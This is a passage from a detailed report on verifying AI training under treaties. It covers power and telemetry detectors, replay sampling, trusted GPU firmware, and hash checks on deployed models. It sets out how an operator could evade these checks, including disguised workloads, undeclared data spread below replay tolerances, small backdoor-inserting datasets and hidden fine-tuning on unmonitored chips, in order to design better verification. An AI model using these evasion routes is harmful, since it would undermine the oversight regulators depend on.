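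Some of those episodes lasted only about five seconds, while training on Souly and colleagues' harmful documents would take about half a minute on one H100. A probe on every GPU might therefore catch even a small fine-tuning run in a data centre that was supposed to be running finished models. But the experiment used one GPU and a small model with 168 million weights, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to beat the detector. The detector also needs reference recordings that include all declared work and no hidden training. If some declared work is missing, the detector raises constant false alarms, which the verifier will notice, but if the operator trains during the recordings, it can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

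GPUs also report data on their own activity, called telemetry. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses nine of these readings, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. It learned from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. An operator who owns the GPUs could also falsify the readings unless the hardware prevented it, so using the method against such an operator again requires trusted chips.

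### How much work a power meter can miss

Even a perfect meter can't show exactly how much computation took place, because the energy used by each operation varies. It depends on the number format, the values and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated the most hidden work that a given energy reading could allow:

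$$\beta_{\text{energy}} = h\,\frac{r_{\text{hi}}-r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{cov}}} + \frac{\Delta E_0}{r_{\text{cov}}\,C_{\max}}$$

Here $C_{\max}$ is the number of operations the machine could perform in the period, and $h$ is the share of that capacity used by declared work. $r_{\text{hi}}$ and $r_{\text{lo}}$ are the highest and lowest plausible energies for a declared operation, and $r_{\text{cov}}$ is the lowest plausible energy for a hidden operation. $\Delta E_0$ is the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads. The result is a fraction of the machine's capacity. The true limit may be lower, since hidden work must also fit into the machine's spare time.

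Suppose declared work uses half the machine's capacity, each declared operation takes between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy, and each hidden operation takes at least 0.8. Ignoring overheads, hidden work equal to 0.5 × 0.4/0.8, or a quarter of the machine's capacity, could go undetected in the energy reading.

Measurements on A100 GPUs put the worst-case limit on hidden work at 1.16 times a GPU's full-speed work. The limit can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. It assumes that every condition favours the cheat at once, but the researchers also found a workable schedule that hid at least 0.41. When they let the verifier impose several restrictions and re-run the declared work under known conditions, the limit fell to 0.059, which is still equivalent to about 85 minutes of full-speed work per GPU per day.

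A verifier cannot identify the training data from total energy use or the rhythm of training. A GPU does much the same arithmetic whether a batch contains poetry or code for attacking computers. If the prover has declared a training run, the verifier learns nothing new from a meter that detects training. Power monitoring is useful mainly for showing that a site is not training at all, or that no large second run is taking place.

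### Who can run a replay

The verifier still needs replay to connect the declared data to the weights. A replay uses the prover's data, code and weights, so the hardware it runs on determines who might gain access to them.

A cluster that both sides trusted could do the most, because it could repeat the training, search the data for forbidden material and release only the verdict. But rival states may be unable to agree on a chip that neither suspects the other of secretly compromising. Cankaya's overview therefore proposes combining machines that each side trusts separately, placed inside the prover's facility with no outside connection. Both sides' machines would check the same sample and compare results, and only an answer in an agreed format could leave.

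The heavy calculations could still run on ordinary GPUs. The computer in charge would send them the inputs but withhold the declared result. A compromised GPU could not copy the answer, so it would have to do the calculation to pass. This works best with exact replay, since otherwise the two sides' machines could disagree about an honest run.

If the verifier owns the replay hardware, it can be sure which program ran and can search the data with its own tools, but the prover then has to worry about leaks. If physical isolation limited leaks to a kilobit a second, stealing a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 250 years, while stealing a two-kilobyte description of a secret training method would take 16 seconds. Limits on outgoing traffic therefore protect weights much better than they protect ideas or short private documents.

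If the prover owns the hardware, the prover's secrets are safe, but the verifier can check much less. It can compare the hashes of the inputs and outputs with the taps' records, and measure how much data and time the replay used. It can't read the data, so a replay with forbidden documents would look the same as one with permitted documents. The verifier would also need to know that the machine held no undeclared data or stored answers when the replay began.

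*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* explores what a verifier could still prove without seeing confidential information. It proposes showing that a data centre's work divides into small, separate pieces. Answering a user needs only a fixed model, a prompt (about two megabytes for a million tokens) and a modest amount of computation. A training step for a very large model also needs the current weights and optimizer state, which may take up 10 to 20 terabytes. Limiting the size of each piece could therefore permit answers while ruling out frontier training, but it might not rule out fine-tuning a small model, which involves much less data and computation.

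### Checking the model in use

A developer could pass every check on a training run, then fine-tune the finished model on undeclared data. To detect this, the verifier can keep a hash of the final verified weights and compare it with the hash of the model in use.

Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in trusted execution environments, describes a tool called Modelwrap. It downloads a specified version of a model, arranges the files in a standard way and builds a Merkle tree over them. The trusted execution environment receives the tree's root when it starts. Anyone can check the root by downloading the same public model and repeating the process.

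Tinfoil's method requires trust in the protected hardware. Without that trust, a tap on the storage network could hash the weights as the servers load them. The verifier could also use the verified weights to recompute a sample of the model's recorded answers. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports reproducing a model's calculations bit for bit with software on an ordinary processor, so the verifier might not need the same GPU.

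The hashes can differ even if nobody fine-tuned the model, because developers often store weights with fewer digits before release to save memory. The prover would have to declare that conversion so that the verifier could repeat it. Low-rank fine-tuning can also leave the hash unchanged, because a developer may store the added weights in a separate file, so the verifier has to check every file that the system loads.

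All this covers only models the verifier knows are in use. Cankaya's overview suggests a treaty rule requiring approval for every AI system before use, even inside the company that made it. This would extend the hash check to private models running on monitored chips.

### Plan A and unmonitored chips

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The plan recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its verification scheme includes ways to let monitored data centres run finished models while making it hard to train new ones.

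One measure is to remove the fast network that GPUs in different racks use to exchange gradients. The slower network, which carries prompts and answers, could also have a speed limit. At 10 megabytes a second per rack, sending one gradient for a model with a trillion weights would take more than a day, even at one byte per weight. Plan A would add memory wipes to remove unapproved material, and taps and replay to check that each output came from an approved model. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports experiments on AI chips in which limits on network speed separated training from running a model.

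If most data centres couldn't train large models, verifiers could concentrate their checks of training data on the few sites that could. But a speed limit between racks doesn't stop a prover from fine-tuning a model that fits inside one rack. The prover might also fine-tune a model elsewhere and bring in the result as a small file disguised as user data. Memory wipes would help only if they were frequent and thorough, and Amodo's first test suggests they are neither yet.

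Plan A also has to allow for chips that nobody monitors. At the optimistic end of its estimates, these would hold about 0.1% of the world's computing power, or the equivalent of 10,000 H100s if the world had the equivalent of 10 million. At the speed Shavit assumed, they would need about 28 hours to perform $10^{24}$ operations, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought both governments could probably build covert projects, and another thought a more efficient algorithm might make modest hardware dangerous. Plan A includes measures to slow research on algorithms, but these would not prevent training on a small undeclared dataset, which needs neither a new algorithm nor many chips.

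A prover could use a single unmonitored GPU with enough memory to insert a backdoor into a model. If it then ran the altered model on monitored chips, comparing hashes could expose the change. If it kept the model on unmonitored chips, no tap or power meter would record it, and the verifier would have to find the chips through sales records, inspections, intelligence or whistleblowers.

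## Whether rivals would accept trusted firmware on every GPU

A complete log kept by the chips could expose a single undeclared document, but a rival state would believe the log only if it trusted the firmware. Researchers who prefer other methods often assume that rivals never would, and call the idea politically infeasible. That phrase combines four objections: states fear backdoors (hidden ways to get into a chip or control it), chipmakers fear losing sales, nobody can refit every chip already sold, and neither side can show that a complex chip is free of hidden functions. Governments and companies may change their minds, but the problems of old chips and hidden functions would remain even between states that wanted an agreement.

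### States fear backdoors

China has already accused NVIDIA, an American company, of building a backdoor into its chips. In 2025, after the United States lifted export restrictions on NVIDIA's H20 chip, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had backdoor access, as PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports. The regulator also demanded documents about the alleged backdoor, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, which can disable a chip remotely.

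The accusation came soon after members of both parties in Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Foreign buyers would have had reason to worry about the bill, which would require chipmakers to include technology for tracking exported chips. It left room for further measures, including remote kill switches, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*.

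Firmware can log training without being able to disable a chip, but some designs would come close to giving it that ability. In one version of Shavit's proposal, each chip pauses until a server that the verifier trusts acknowledges its latest hash, so whoever ran that server could stop the chips by not replying. Firmware updates raise a similar problem. If the verifier doesn't trust the chipmaker to approve updates, Baker and colleagues suggest having the verifier approve them instead. If the verifier were the US government, a Chinese data centre might then need its permission to update its own chips.

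Ansari rates remote disabling as politically speculative because many states would refuse to give anyone that much power over them. Designers could avoid part of the problem by storing the hashes on the chip and requiring both governments to sign every firmware update. This would prevent either government from secretly installing new firmware, but it would also let either one block an urgent security fix.

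China complained about a function that a rival might control alone. That complaint is poor evidence of how China would respond to firmware that both governments had written and inspected, and that the United States had also installed on its own chips. Neither government appears to have offered the other such an arrangement.

### Chipmakers fear lost sales

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August 2025, NVIDIA argued that built-in controls would help hackers and "fracture trust in U.S. technology". Its main example was the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip that let the government read protected messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access made users distrust it. NVIDIA said it would still support optional software that customers control, such as tools for monitoring performance.

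The Clipper Chip is a good argument against giving a government access to a chip's contents, but a weaker one against a log that releases only hashes and whose design anyone can inspect. Logging firmware would still need deep access to the chip, though, and a mistake in it could give an attacker the same access.

NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to resist. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long favoured looser export controls, and in 2025 the company led lobbying that removed an earlier chip bill from the annual defence package (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

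NVIDIA's engineers may have been less doubtful. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, said in November that company representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview from MIT Technology Review. Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

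On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang was due to face Congress over reports that advanced chips had reached China, NVIDIA changed its policy on Fleet Intelligence, a tool that reports where each chip is. The tool was optional when NVIDIA introduced and defended it in 2025, but companies outside the United States that rent out NVIDIA's GPUs will now have to use it. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and the US Commerce Department uses its records in audits.

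By 9 December the Chip Security Act was in the House's final version of the defence bill. The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

Chipmakers' resistance therefore looks weaker than their public statements suggested, because they gave way when their own legislature pressed them hard enough. A rival government has no such power over them. The same defence bill may also make a treaty harder. For at least 18 months, it would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Blackwell, NVIDIA's generation after the H100 and H200. The fewer American chips China uses, the more a treaty would depend on firmware in Chinese chips, which American inspectors would have to trust.

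### Location checks and training logs

Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from data about its server and the delay in its signals, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a message within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the sender. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

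Under the strictest option in the Chip Security Act, as drafted, a GPU would have to signal its location when it comes online. A chipmaker could instead comply through inspections of data centres or statements by companies.

Logging training requires much more of the chip than checking its location. In a location check, an owner can delay the chip's reply but can't make it arrive early, so the main secret to protect is the key the chip uses to sign its reply. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that an owner who extracted the key could fake the location. To log training, the firmware has to run all the time, find the weights and data in memory, and accurately record a computation that the owner controls.

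The owner may also try to evade the firmware's checks. In Baker and colleagues' design, the owner declares which parts of memory hold training data, and the chip's software checks the declaration. But the owner could encode extra training data inside harmless-looking inputs, or have a model generate the data inside the cluster. Baker and colleagues say that how to check the code and data despite such disguises is an open research problem.

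Ansari's ratings reflect this difference. Software-only location checks are possible in the near term, and by one estimate would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Even counting a chip's operations in a way its owner can't falsify still needs research. The H100 already has counters for this, but engineers designed them for debugging, and they are accessible through the chip's ordinary firmware interfaces. A log of training data would have to do more than count operations. The success of Fleet Intelligence would be weak evidence that companies or states would accept training logs, since a GPU in an approved city can train on anything.

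### Chips already sold

Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Fleet Intelligence covers 100,000 GPUs, equal to about 2.5% of the 2023 shipments.

A firmware update might be enough for some chips. Many let their owner turn off secure boot, which prevents a chip from starting with unapproved software, and an update could remove that option. But manufacturers who tried this on other devices left flaws that attackers could exploit. The first code a chip runs often can't be changed, so an update couldn't fix a flaw in it.

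Some owners would also refuse any update, since an owner who got chips by breaking export rules is unlikely to install software that reveals them. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, contracts and other documents and found computing projects worth $3.2 billion with links to restricted NVIDIA chips. If all that money went on GPUs at $30,000 each, it would buy about 107,000, but the real number must be lower because the total includes plans that may never go ahead.

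This problem should shrink over time if new chips carry the firmware, because developers eventually stop using old chips for their largest models. It won't disappear for small datasets, since GPUs can still fine-tune models long after they become too slow for frontier training.

### Showing that a chip has no hidden functions

Nuclear arms control is the closest precedent. An inspector who wants to confirm that an object is a warhead can measure its radiation, but the measurements could reveal secrets of the warhead's design. The two sides therefore need a device that takes the measurements and shows only "yes" or "no". The warhead's owner must believe that the device leaks nothing else, and the inspector must believe the answer.

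Researchers have worked on such electronics for three decades and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips, whereas an H100 GPU has 80 billion transistors. There is still no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

Looking inside the chip doesn't fully solve the problem. Researchers have hidden functions in chips by changing only the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity. This added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, citing work that suggests careful scanning could detect some hidden analogue circuits, though it would not necessarily reveal altered dopants.

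One proposal is for inspectors to take a random sample of chips apart layer by layer, scan each layer, and compare the scans with the published design. The design could also contain a backdoor, so experts would have to examine it separately. Scanning destroys the chip, which limits how many the inspectors can check.

If a prover had altered 1% of its 100,000 GPUs, inspectors who could recognise every altered chip would need to scan 459 to have a 99% chance of finding at least one. Scanning destroys the chips, which at $30,000 each would cost about $14 million. If the prover had altered only one GPU, the same inspection would have less than a 0.5% chance of finding it, and that GPU could be enough to hide a small dataset by signing false records. Sampling works much better against a large secret training run, which would need thousands of altered chips.

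Accidental flaws are a problem too. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protected computing and secure start-up. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high-level certification. Ansari describes repeated successful attacks on SGX, Intel's earlier trusted execution environment, as a warning that such protection is hard to achieve. A state could practise an attack in private on chips it had bought and use it only once it worked reliably, which would make covert cheating less risky.

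Secure boot on iPhones has improved. Getting around it was common in the early to mid-2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose owners haven't updated them for several years. AI chipmakers could improve too. Security experts told Baker and colleagues that these companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products and are hard to persuade to give up speed for security. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, protections built into AI chips will have flaws that nobody can repair, though they say existing protections might be good enough.

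### How long trusted chips would take

Estimates of development time differ partly because they cover different amounts of work. Scher and Thiergart assume strong government support and count only the design and testing of one device that could be added to existing chips. Ansari repeats an earlier estimate for counters built into new chips, which includes the time for those chips to spread. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the time needed to take chips designed specifically for verification from the first specification to certification and installation across whole clusters.

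| Hardware | Estimated time | Ready if work started at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Device added to existing chips (Scher and Thiergart) | Under 2 years, before installation | By the end of 2028 |
| Counters built into new chips (Ansari) | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 years to spread | Mid-2032 to the end of 2034 |
| Chips designed for verification (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 6 to 10 years | End of 2032 to the end of 2036 |

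Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have a reason to emphasise the delay, because they propose cryptographic proofs as a faster alternative, but the upper part of Ansari's range overlaps with theirs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also say that open hardware would take even longer, because countries would have to agree on the design.

In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program or circuit meets its specification. Baker and colleagues expect progress in AI to help make this easier, which could shorten the design stage. Factories would still have to make the chips, and data centres would have to install them.

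### The case that rivals could accept it

Supporters can argue that companies on both sides of a possible treaty already have some of the necessary technology and their own reasons to improve it. The H100 is sold with secure boot and secret keys built in at the factory, and it can sign statements about its firmware. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, has also developed or announced protected computing for AI chips, as have Google and Graphcore. The UK AI Security Institute has used protected computing to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology organisation.

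Inspectors could concentrate on a root of trust, a small component that checks the rest of the system's software, without having to understand all 80 billion transistors. OpenTitan and Caliptra are existing open-source designs, so American and Chinese engineers could examine the same plans. The software around such a component could also be small. Some open-source hypervisors, programs that keep different parts of a computer's work separate, have tens of thousands of lines of code, whereas the Linux operating system has millions.

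A simple root of trust would make the inspection easier, but inspectors would still need to confirm that it was in control. Baker and colleagues warn that it could be a decoy that isn't properly connected to the parts it is supposed to check. Partly for this reason, they suggest watching the chips being made as well as scanning a sample afterwards. Companies would worry about revealing their designs, although Baker and colleagues note that thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the leading AI chip technology.

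Inspections could also allow a lower standard of hardware security. Ansari argues that a treaty should require chips that reveal tampering rather than tamper-proof chips, which is closer to how the International Atomic Energy Agency works. Chips that reveal tampering are a more realistic goal when the threat is an owner who opens a chip, but they offer less protection against a flaw that leaves no physical trace or a function that the manufacturer hid before delivery.

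A gradual start might reduce political resistance. Companies could first use logging for their own security or to win customers, and governments could later accept the same logs as evidence. NVIDIA's 2025 statement did not rule out software that customers choose to run. But Fleet Intelligence went from a voluntary tool to a requirement for some customers in about a year. A Chinese company considering a voluntary logging scheme could reasonably expect the same to happen again.

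The best argument against calling trusted firmware politically infeasible is that a crisis can quickly change what governments will accept. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, which both led to rapid international cooperation, in the first case between the United States and the Soviet Union. A disaster or near miss involving AI might do the same. Governments could then accept inspectors within months, but they couldn't produce new chips that quickly. A crisis would help the case for trusted firmware only if someone had already developed and tested it. Otherwise governments would probably start with the measures that Scher and Thiergart say they could use immediately, such as counting chips in data centres and installing cameras.

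### Firmware on only some chips

For years, any agreement would have to work with a mixture of chips, some with trusted firmware and some without. The value of partial coverage depends on what the verifier wants to know.

Putting trusted firmware on only some GPUs does little to rule out secret training, because a cheater can use the chips without it. In Shavit's example, a company has 100,000 H100s and a forbidden run takes $1.27 \times 10^{26}$ operations. If 95% of the GPUs had logging firmware, the other 5,000 could finish the run in about 294 days. One GPU without the firmware would be enough to train on Souly and colleagues' 250 harmful documents.

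Partial coverage is more useful for checking a declared run. A developer could carry out that run entirely on chips with the firmware and give the verifier a full record, whatever its other chips were doing. Every chip in the cluster would need the firmware, including the ordinary processors that give the GPUs instructions. Baker and colleagues warn that a single unmonitored processor could send unlogged data or commands, and they suggest that the protected chips check one another before they start work. One fully covered cluster would therefore give better evidence about training data than the same number of covered chips spread across many clusters. That evidence still would not cover a copy of the finished model that the developer fine-tuned and kept on uncovered GPUs.

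Coverage also has to be fair. NVIDIA's new requirement applies only to certain companies outside the United States, which suits export control but would be a poor model for a treaty. China would have little reason to accept logs on its own chips if American developers could train without them.

### What would settle the question

A blind trial could test the objection about hidden functions. One team would secretly alter the circuits, dopants or firmware of some chips, and a second team would try to find the changes with the tools and time treaty inspectors would have. Teams from rival states could then swap roles. If inspectors repeatedly missed the changes, diplomacy would not make the chips trustworthy. If they found nearly all of them at a reasonable cost, the technical case against trusted firmware would be much weaker. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend pilot projects first, then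 attacks by the best available experts, and only then mass production.

Little money has gone into finding out whether rivals would accept trusted firmware on every GPU. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and expected another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. Replacing 4 million GPUs would cost thousands of times as much, so governments could pay for far more testing before they had to decide whether to replace them.

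If the Chip Security Act passes, sales will provide evidence of whether foreign customers accept chips that report their location. If they keep buying, the industry's warnings about lost trust will look exaggerated, at least for location checks. If they switch to other suppliers, a demand for training logs would probably drive away more of them than location checks did.

Only an offer can show whether rival states would agree. The United States could propose a small joint cluster running firmware that both governments have inspected and must approve, and let Chinese inspectors examine American chips on the same terms. Beijing's refusal of the offer, or Washington's refusal to make it, would be much better evidence of political infeasibility than Beijing's complaint about the H20.

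## How small an undeclared dataset can be and still be caught

Without trusted firmware, a verifier who relies on replay can miss undeclared data in two ways. The data may change the weights so little that the change passes for hardware noise, or the verifier may never replay the segment where the prover used it. More precise replays reduce only the first risk, and replaying more segments reduces only the second, so a detection rate means little unless it accounts for both.

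### When hardware noise hides the data

A verifier can replay honest segments many times and record the reproduction error (the gap in the weights as a share of the segment's movement). The results form a distribution, and the verifier sets the tolerance high enough that honest errors rarely exceed it. If each honest segment exceeds the tolerance with an independent probability $\alpha$, a verifier who replays $k$ segments will raise at least one false alarm with probability

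$$A = 1-(1-\alpha)^k$$

To keep $A$, the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest run, at 1%, the chance per replay, $\alpha$, can be about 0.1% for 10 replays but only 0.001% for 1,000. *OVIG* reports a wrongful rejection rate of 0.433% without its safety margin, and at that rate a verifier making 100 checks would wrongly reject an honest run about 35% of the time. The margin allows for more honest noise, but it also lets more cheating go undetected.

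Undeclared data moves the declared weights away from where honest training would have left them. Let $s$ be the size of that shift and $r$ the honest error, both as fractions of the segment's movement. A model has so many weights that two unrelated changes are usually almost at right angles, so the verifier would measure an error of about

$$\sqrt{r^2+s^2}$$

Suppose honest errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.020 and a standard deviation of 0.002. Both figures are assumed. A verifier who replays 1,000 segments and accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm would set the tolerance at about 0.0285. Undeclared data would then have an even chance of detection if it shifted the weights by 2% of the segment's movement. Replaying only ten segments would allow a lower tolerance, but the shift needed for an even chance of detection would fall only to 1.7%.

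Real errors may be less regular. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* found that the differences between an honest GPU and the trusted processor were tiny at most steps but about ten times larger at a few. If one honest segment in a thousand had an error of 0.20, a verifier who replayed all 1,000 would have to set the tolerance above 0.20 or would probably accuse an honest prover. Undeclared data could then shift the weights by almost 20% of the segment's movement without detection. The paper's system avoids such a wide tolerance by recomputing only the outliers at higher precision.

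These distances correspond roughly to amounts of data. The 420,000 tokens of harmful text that gave Souly and colleagues' largest model a backdoor would fill most of one batch in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, so training on them would add about one step to a segment of 1,000. If every step moved the weights equally far in the same direction, the extra step would shift the result by 0.1% of the segment's movement. If the steps went in unrelated directions, they would partly cancel out, so the whole segment would move the weights only about 32 times as far as one step, and the extra step would shift the result by about 3%. The 2% threshold lies between these figures, so a replay might or might not expose the documents.

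Frontier runs use larger batches, which makes detection harder. If the prover mixed the harmful documents into one batch of 16 million tokens, they would make up 2.6% of it. If they moved the weights about as much per token as the rest of the batch, the shift they caused would be less than 0.1% of the segment's movement, far below the threshold.

Shorter segments make undeclared data easier to detect because an extra training step makes up more of the change in the weights and noise has less time to grow. The table shows how often the undeclared-gradient attack in *OVIG* changed the target answers when the verifier compared weights.

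| Steps per replay | Qwen3-4B | BERT-large | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% |
| 400 | 31% | 11% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

Comparing gradients stopped the attack at every segment length. For ResNet-152, shortening the replayed segment was not enough to stop the attack, so the choice of measurement can matter more than the segment's length.

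The tolerance also has to allow for differences between the prover's and verifier's hardware. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi et al., 2024) repeated single training steps of two small image classifiers. On the same GPU, the repeated weights were usually about $10^{-8}$ from the originals. Between an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100, the distance reached $10^{-6}$. A verifier that set the tolerance using only its own GPU could therefore reject an honest prover whose error was 100 times as large.

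Better mathematics might reduce the tolerance, but probably not soon. *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) proves that each training step has a smallest tolerance that accepts a chosen share of honest results. Nobody knows how to calculate it, because the noise varies with the weights, settings, hardware and software. A fixed tolerance will be too loose at some steps, and Fang and colleagues used this to forge updates that passed the check without real training. They suggest making the tolerance proportional to the size of the update, which also limits how much the declared and replayed updates can differ in direction. If the difference between them is less than 10% of the shorter one's length, the angle between them can't exceed about six degrees.

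### The chance of replaying the right segment

Exact replay would expose even one undeclared document in a segment that the verifier replays, but it does nothing for the segments that the verifier skips. If the prover altered $m$ of $n$ segments and the verifier replays $k$ at random, the chance of catching at least one altered segment is about

$$1-\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

The table applies this to a run of 1,000 segments. It assumes that the verifier never picks the same segment twice and that a replay always exposes an alteration.

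| Altered segments | Chance of detection with 10 replays | Replays needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 900 |
| 10 | 10% | 205 |
| 100 | 65% | 22 |
| 500 | 99.9% | 4 |

If the prover has altered only one segment, the verifier's chance of detecting it equals the share of the run that the verifier replays. For a $100 million training run, a 90% chance of detection would require about $90 million of computing.

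Replaying shorter segments makes detection more likely if the prover altered many steps in a row, but not if it altered only one. Suppose a run has a million steps, the verifier can replay 1% of them, and the prover used undeclared data in 100 consecutive steps. If the verifier replays ten segments of 1,000 steps, it has about a 1% chance of picking the right one. If it replays 10,000 single steps, it has a 63% chance of picking at least one of the altered steps. But the verifier would need the weights before and after every step it picked, so the prover would have to store far more checkpoints.

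Nguyen and colleagues limit this storage by having the verifier draw segments after each pass through the data, so the scientist can delete the rest. They derive the same formula for fabricated segments. With ten draws, a run passes at most 35% of the time if 10% of its segments are fabricated, 3% if 30% are, and 0.1% if half are, which roughly matches their experiments. They warn that revealing a fixed number of draws one pass at a time has a weakness, presumably because a scientist who has seen the last draw knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* avoids this by making a separate secret draw at every step, with the same probability each time.

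Fang and colleagues leave open whether some small set of updates could represent a whole run, so that if those were valid, all the others would be too. Such a set would reduce the number of replays, but it probably doesn't exist for undeclared data. Each replay starts from a declared checkpoint, so if the prover alters one segment and trains honestly from the resulting weights, every other segment will pass. Only replaying the altered segment can expose it, and the verifier doesn't know which one that is.

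Zero-knowledge proofs have the same limit when they cover only a sample of training steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest 500 full-step proofs for claims about data. If the prover altered one step in a run of 100,000, those proofs would have a 0.5% chance of including it, however reliable each proof was.

### Claims that a small sample is enough

Some papers make sampling sound more powerful than this. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a system for auditing fine-tuning, says that "even modest verification efforts achieve substantial detection rates". In its example, a provider alters 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation, and a client who checks 1% of all the blocks has the 65% chance of detection shown in the table. The calculation is correct, and the example fits a provider who saves money by skipping much of the training. But a prover with a small undeclared dataset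 might need to alter only one block, which the same check would catch 1% of the time.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* adds that single-round figures understate how well spot checks deter cheating. That is true for a provider who cheats on every job. With a 1% risk of being caught on each job, the chance of being caught at least once in 100 jobs is 63%. But a prover who wants to put one backdoor into one important model takes the risk only once.

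Choi and colleagues make the narrower claim that a few random replays should catch a prover who adds data evenly across much of the run. This is correct if the addition to each segment is larger than the noise. But if a prover spread 420,000 tokens over 1,000 segments, each would contain only 420 extra tokens, or about a page of text. A verifier that allows a tolerance might replay every segment and detect nothing, while under exact replay every segment would fail. A prover would therefore do best to spread the data thinly if the verifier allows a tolerance, and to put it all into one step if the verifier requires an exact match.

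If a verifier replays 1% of updates exactly, the rate in Liu and Sharma's tests, it has a 99% chance of detecting a prover that altered about 460 updates.

Noise can also make sampling less likely to catch a violation. In an example from *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, the processor checks 10% of steps and the prover forges 40 steps, which gives a 98.5% chance of detection. If the prover can hide the equivalent of ten forged steps within the tolerance, the chance falls only slightly, to about 95.8%. The effect is much larger for a smaller violation. By the same approximate formula, hiding ten of 11 forged steps would reduce the chance of detection from 69% to 10%.

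The system tolerates 50 forged steps, but its designers' worst-case calculation shows that a company could weaken one person's privacy guarantee by a factor of hundreds by aiming all of them at that person's data.

### Cheap tests, full replays and penalties

Choi and colleagues' tests take little compute, so a verifier can run them on every segment rather than a sample, and the results can help it choose which segments to replay. However, the smallest addition in their experiments was about 25 million tokens.

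Liu and Sharma use a check that takes little compute to prevent a different kind of evasion, hidden training between recorded steps. At every step, their system multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed set of vectors, which gives a much smaller matrix, and hashes the result. The verifier can then confirm that the weights at the end of one recorded step are the same as those at the start of the next. A prover can't evade the check by changing only a few weights, because a change that left the smaller matrix the same would have to affect many. But if the prover adds a document to the batch within a recorded step, the weights at the end of that step still match those at the start of the next, and only replaying the step would expose the document.

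A regulator could also replay a few runs completely. Suppose it has enough compute to repeat 5% of all training. It could replay 5% of every run or the whole of one run in twenty, and either plan would have a 5% chance of catching a prover who altered one segment. If the prover altered ten segments of the same run, partial replays of every run would catch it about 40% of the time, while complete replays of randomly chosen runs would catch it only 5% of the time. Partial replays are therefore the better general policy. Complete replay makes sense when one model matters much more than the others, such as one a government plans to use in its armed forces, or when a whistleblower has identified a suspicious run.

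Heavy penalties could make up for a low chance of detection. Let $V$ be what the prover gains from cheating without detection, $L$ the penalty, $p$ the chance that the verifier catches a cheat, and $\eta$ the chance that it wrongly penalises an honest prover. If cheating doesn't save any computation, and leaving out the payment for the work, the conditions in *OVIG* reduce to

$$L > \frac{(1-p)\,V}{p-\eta}$$

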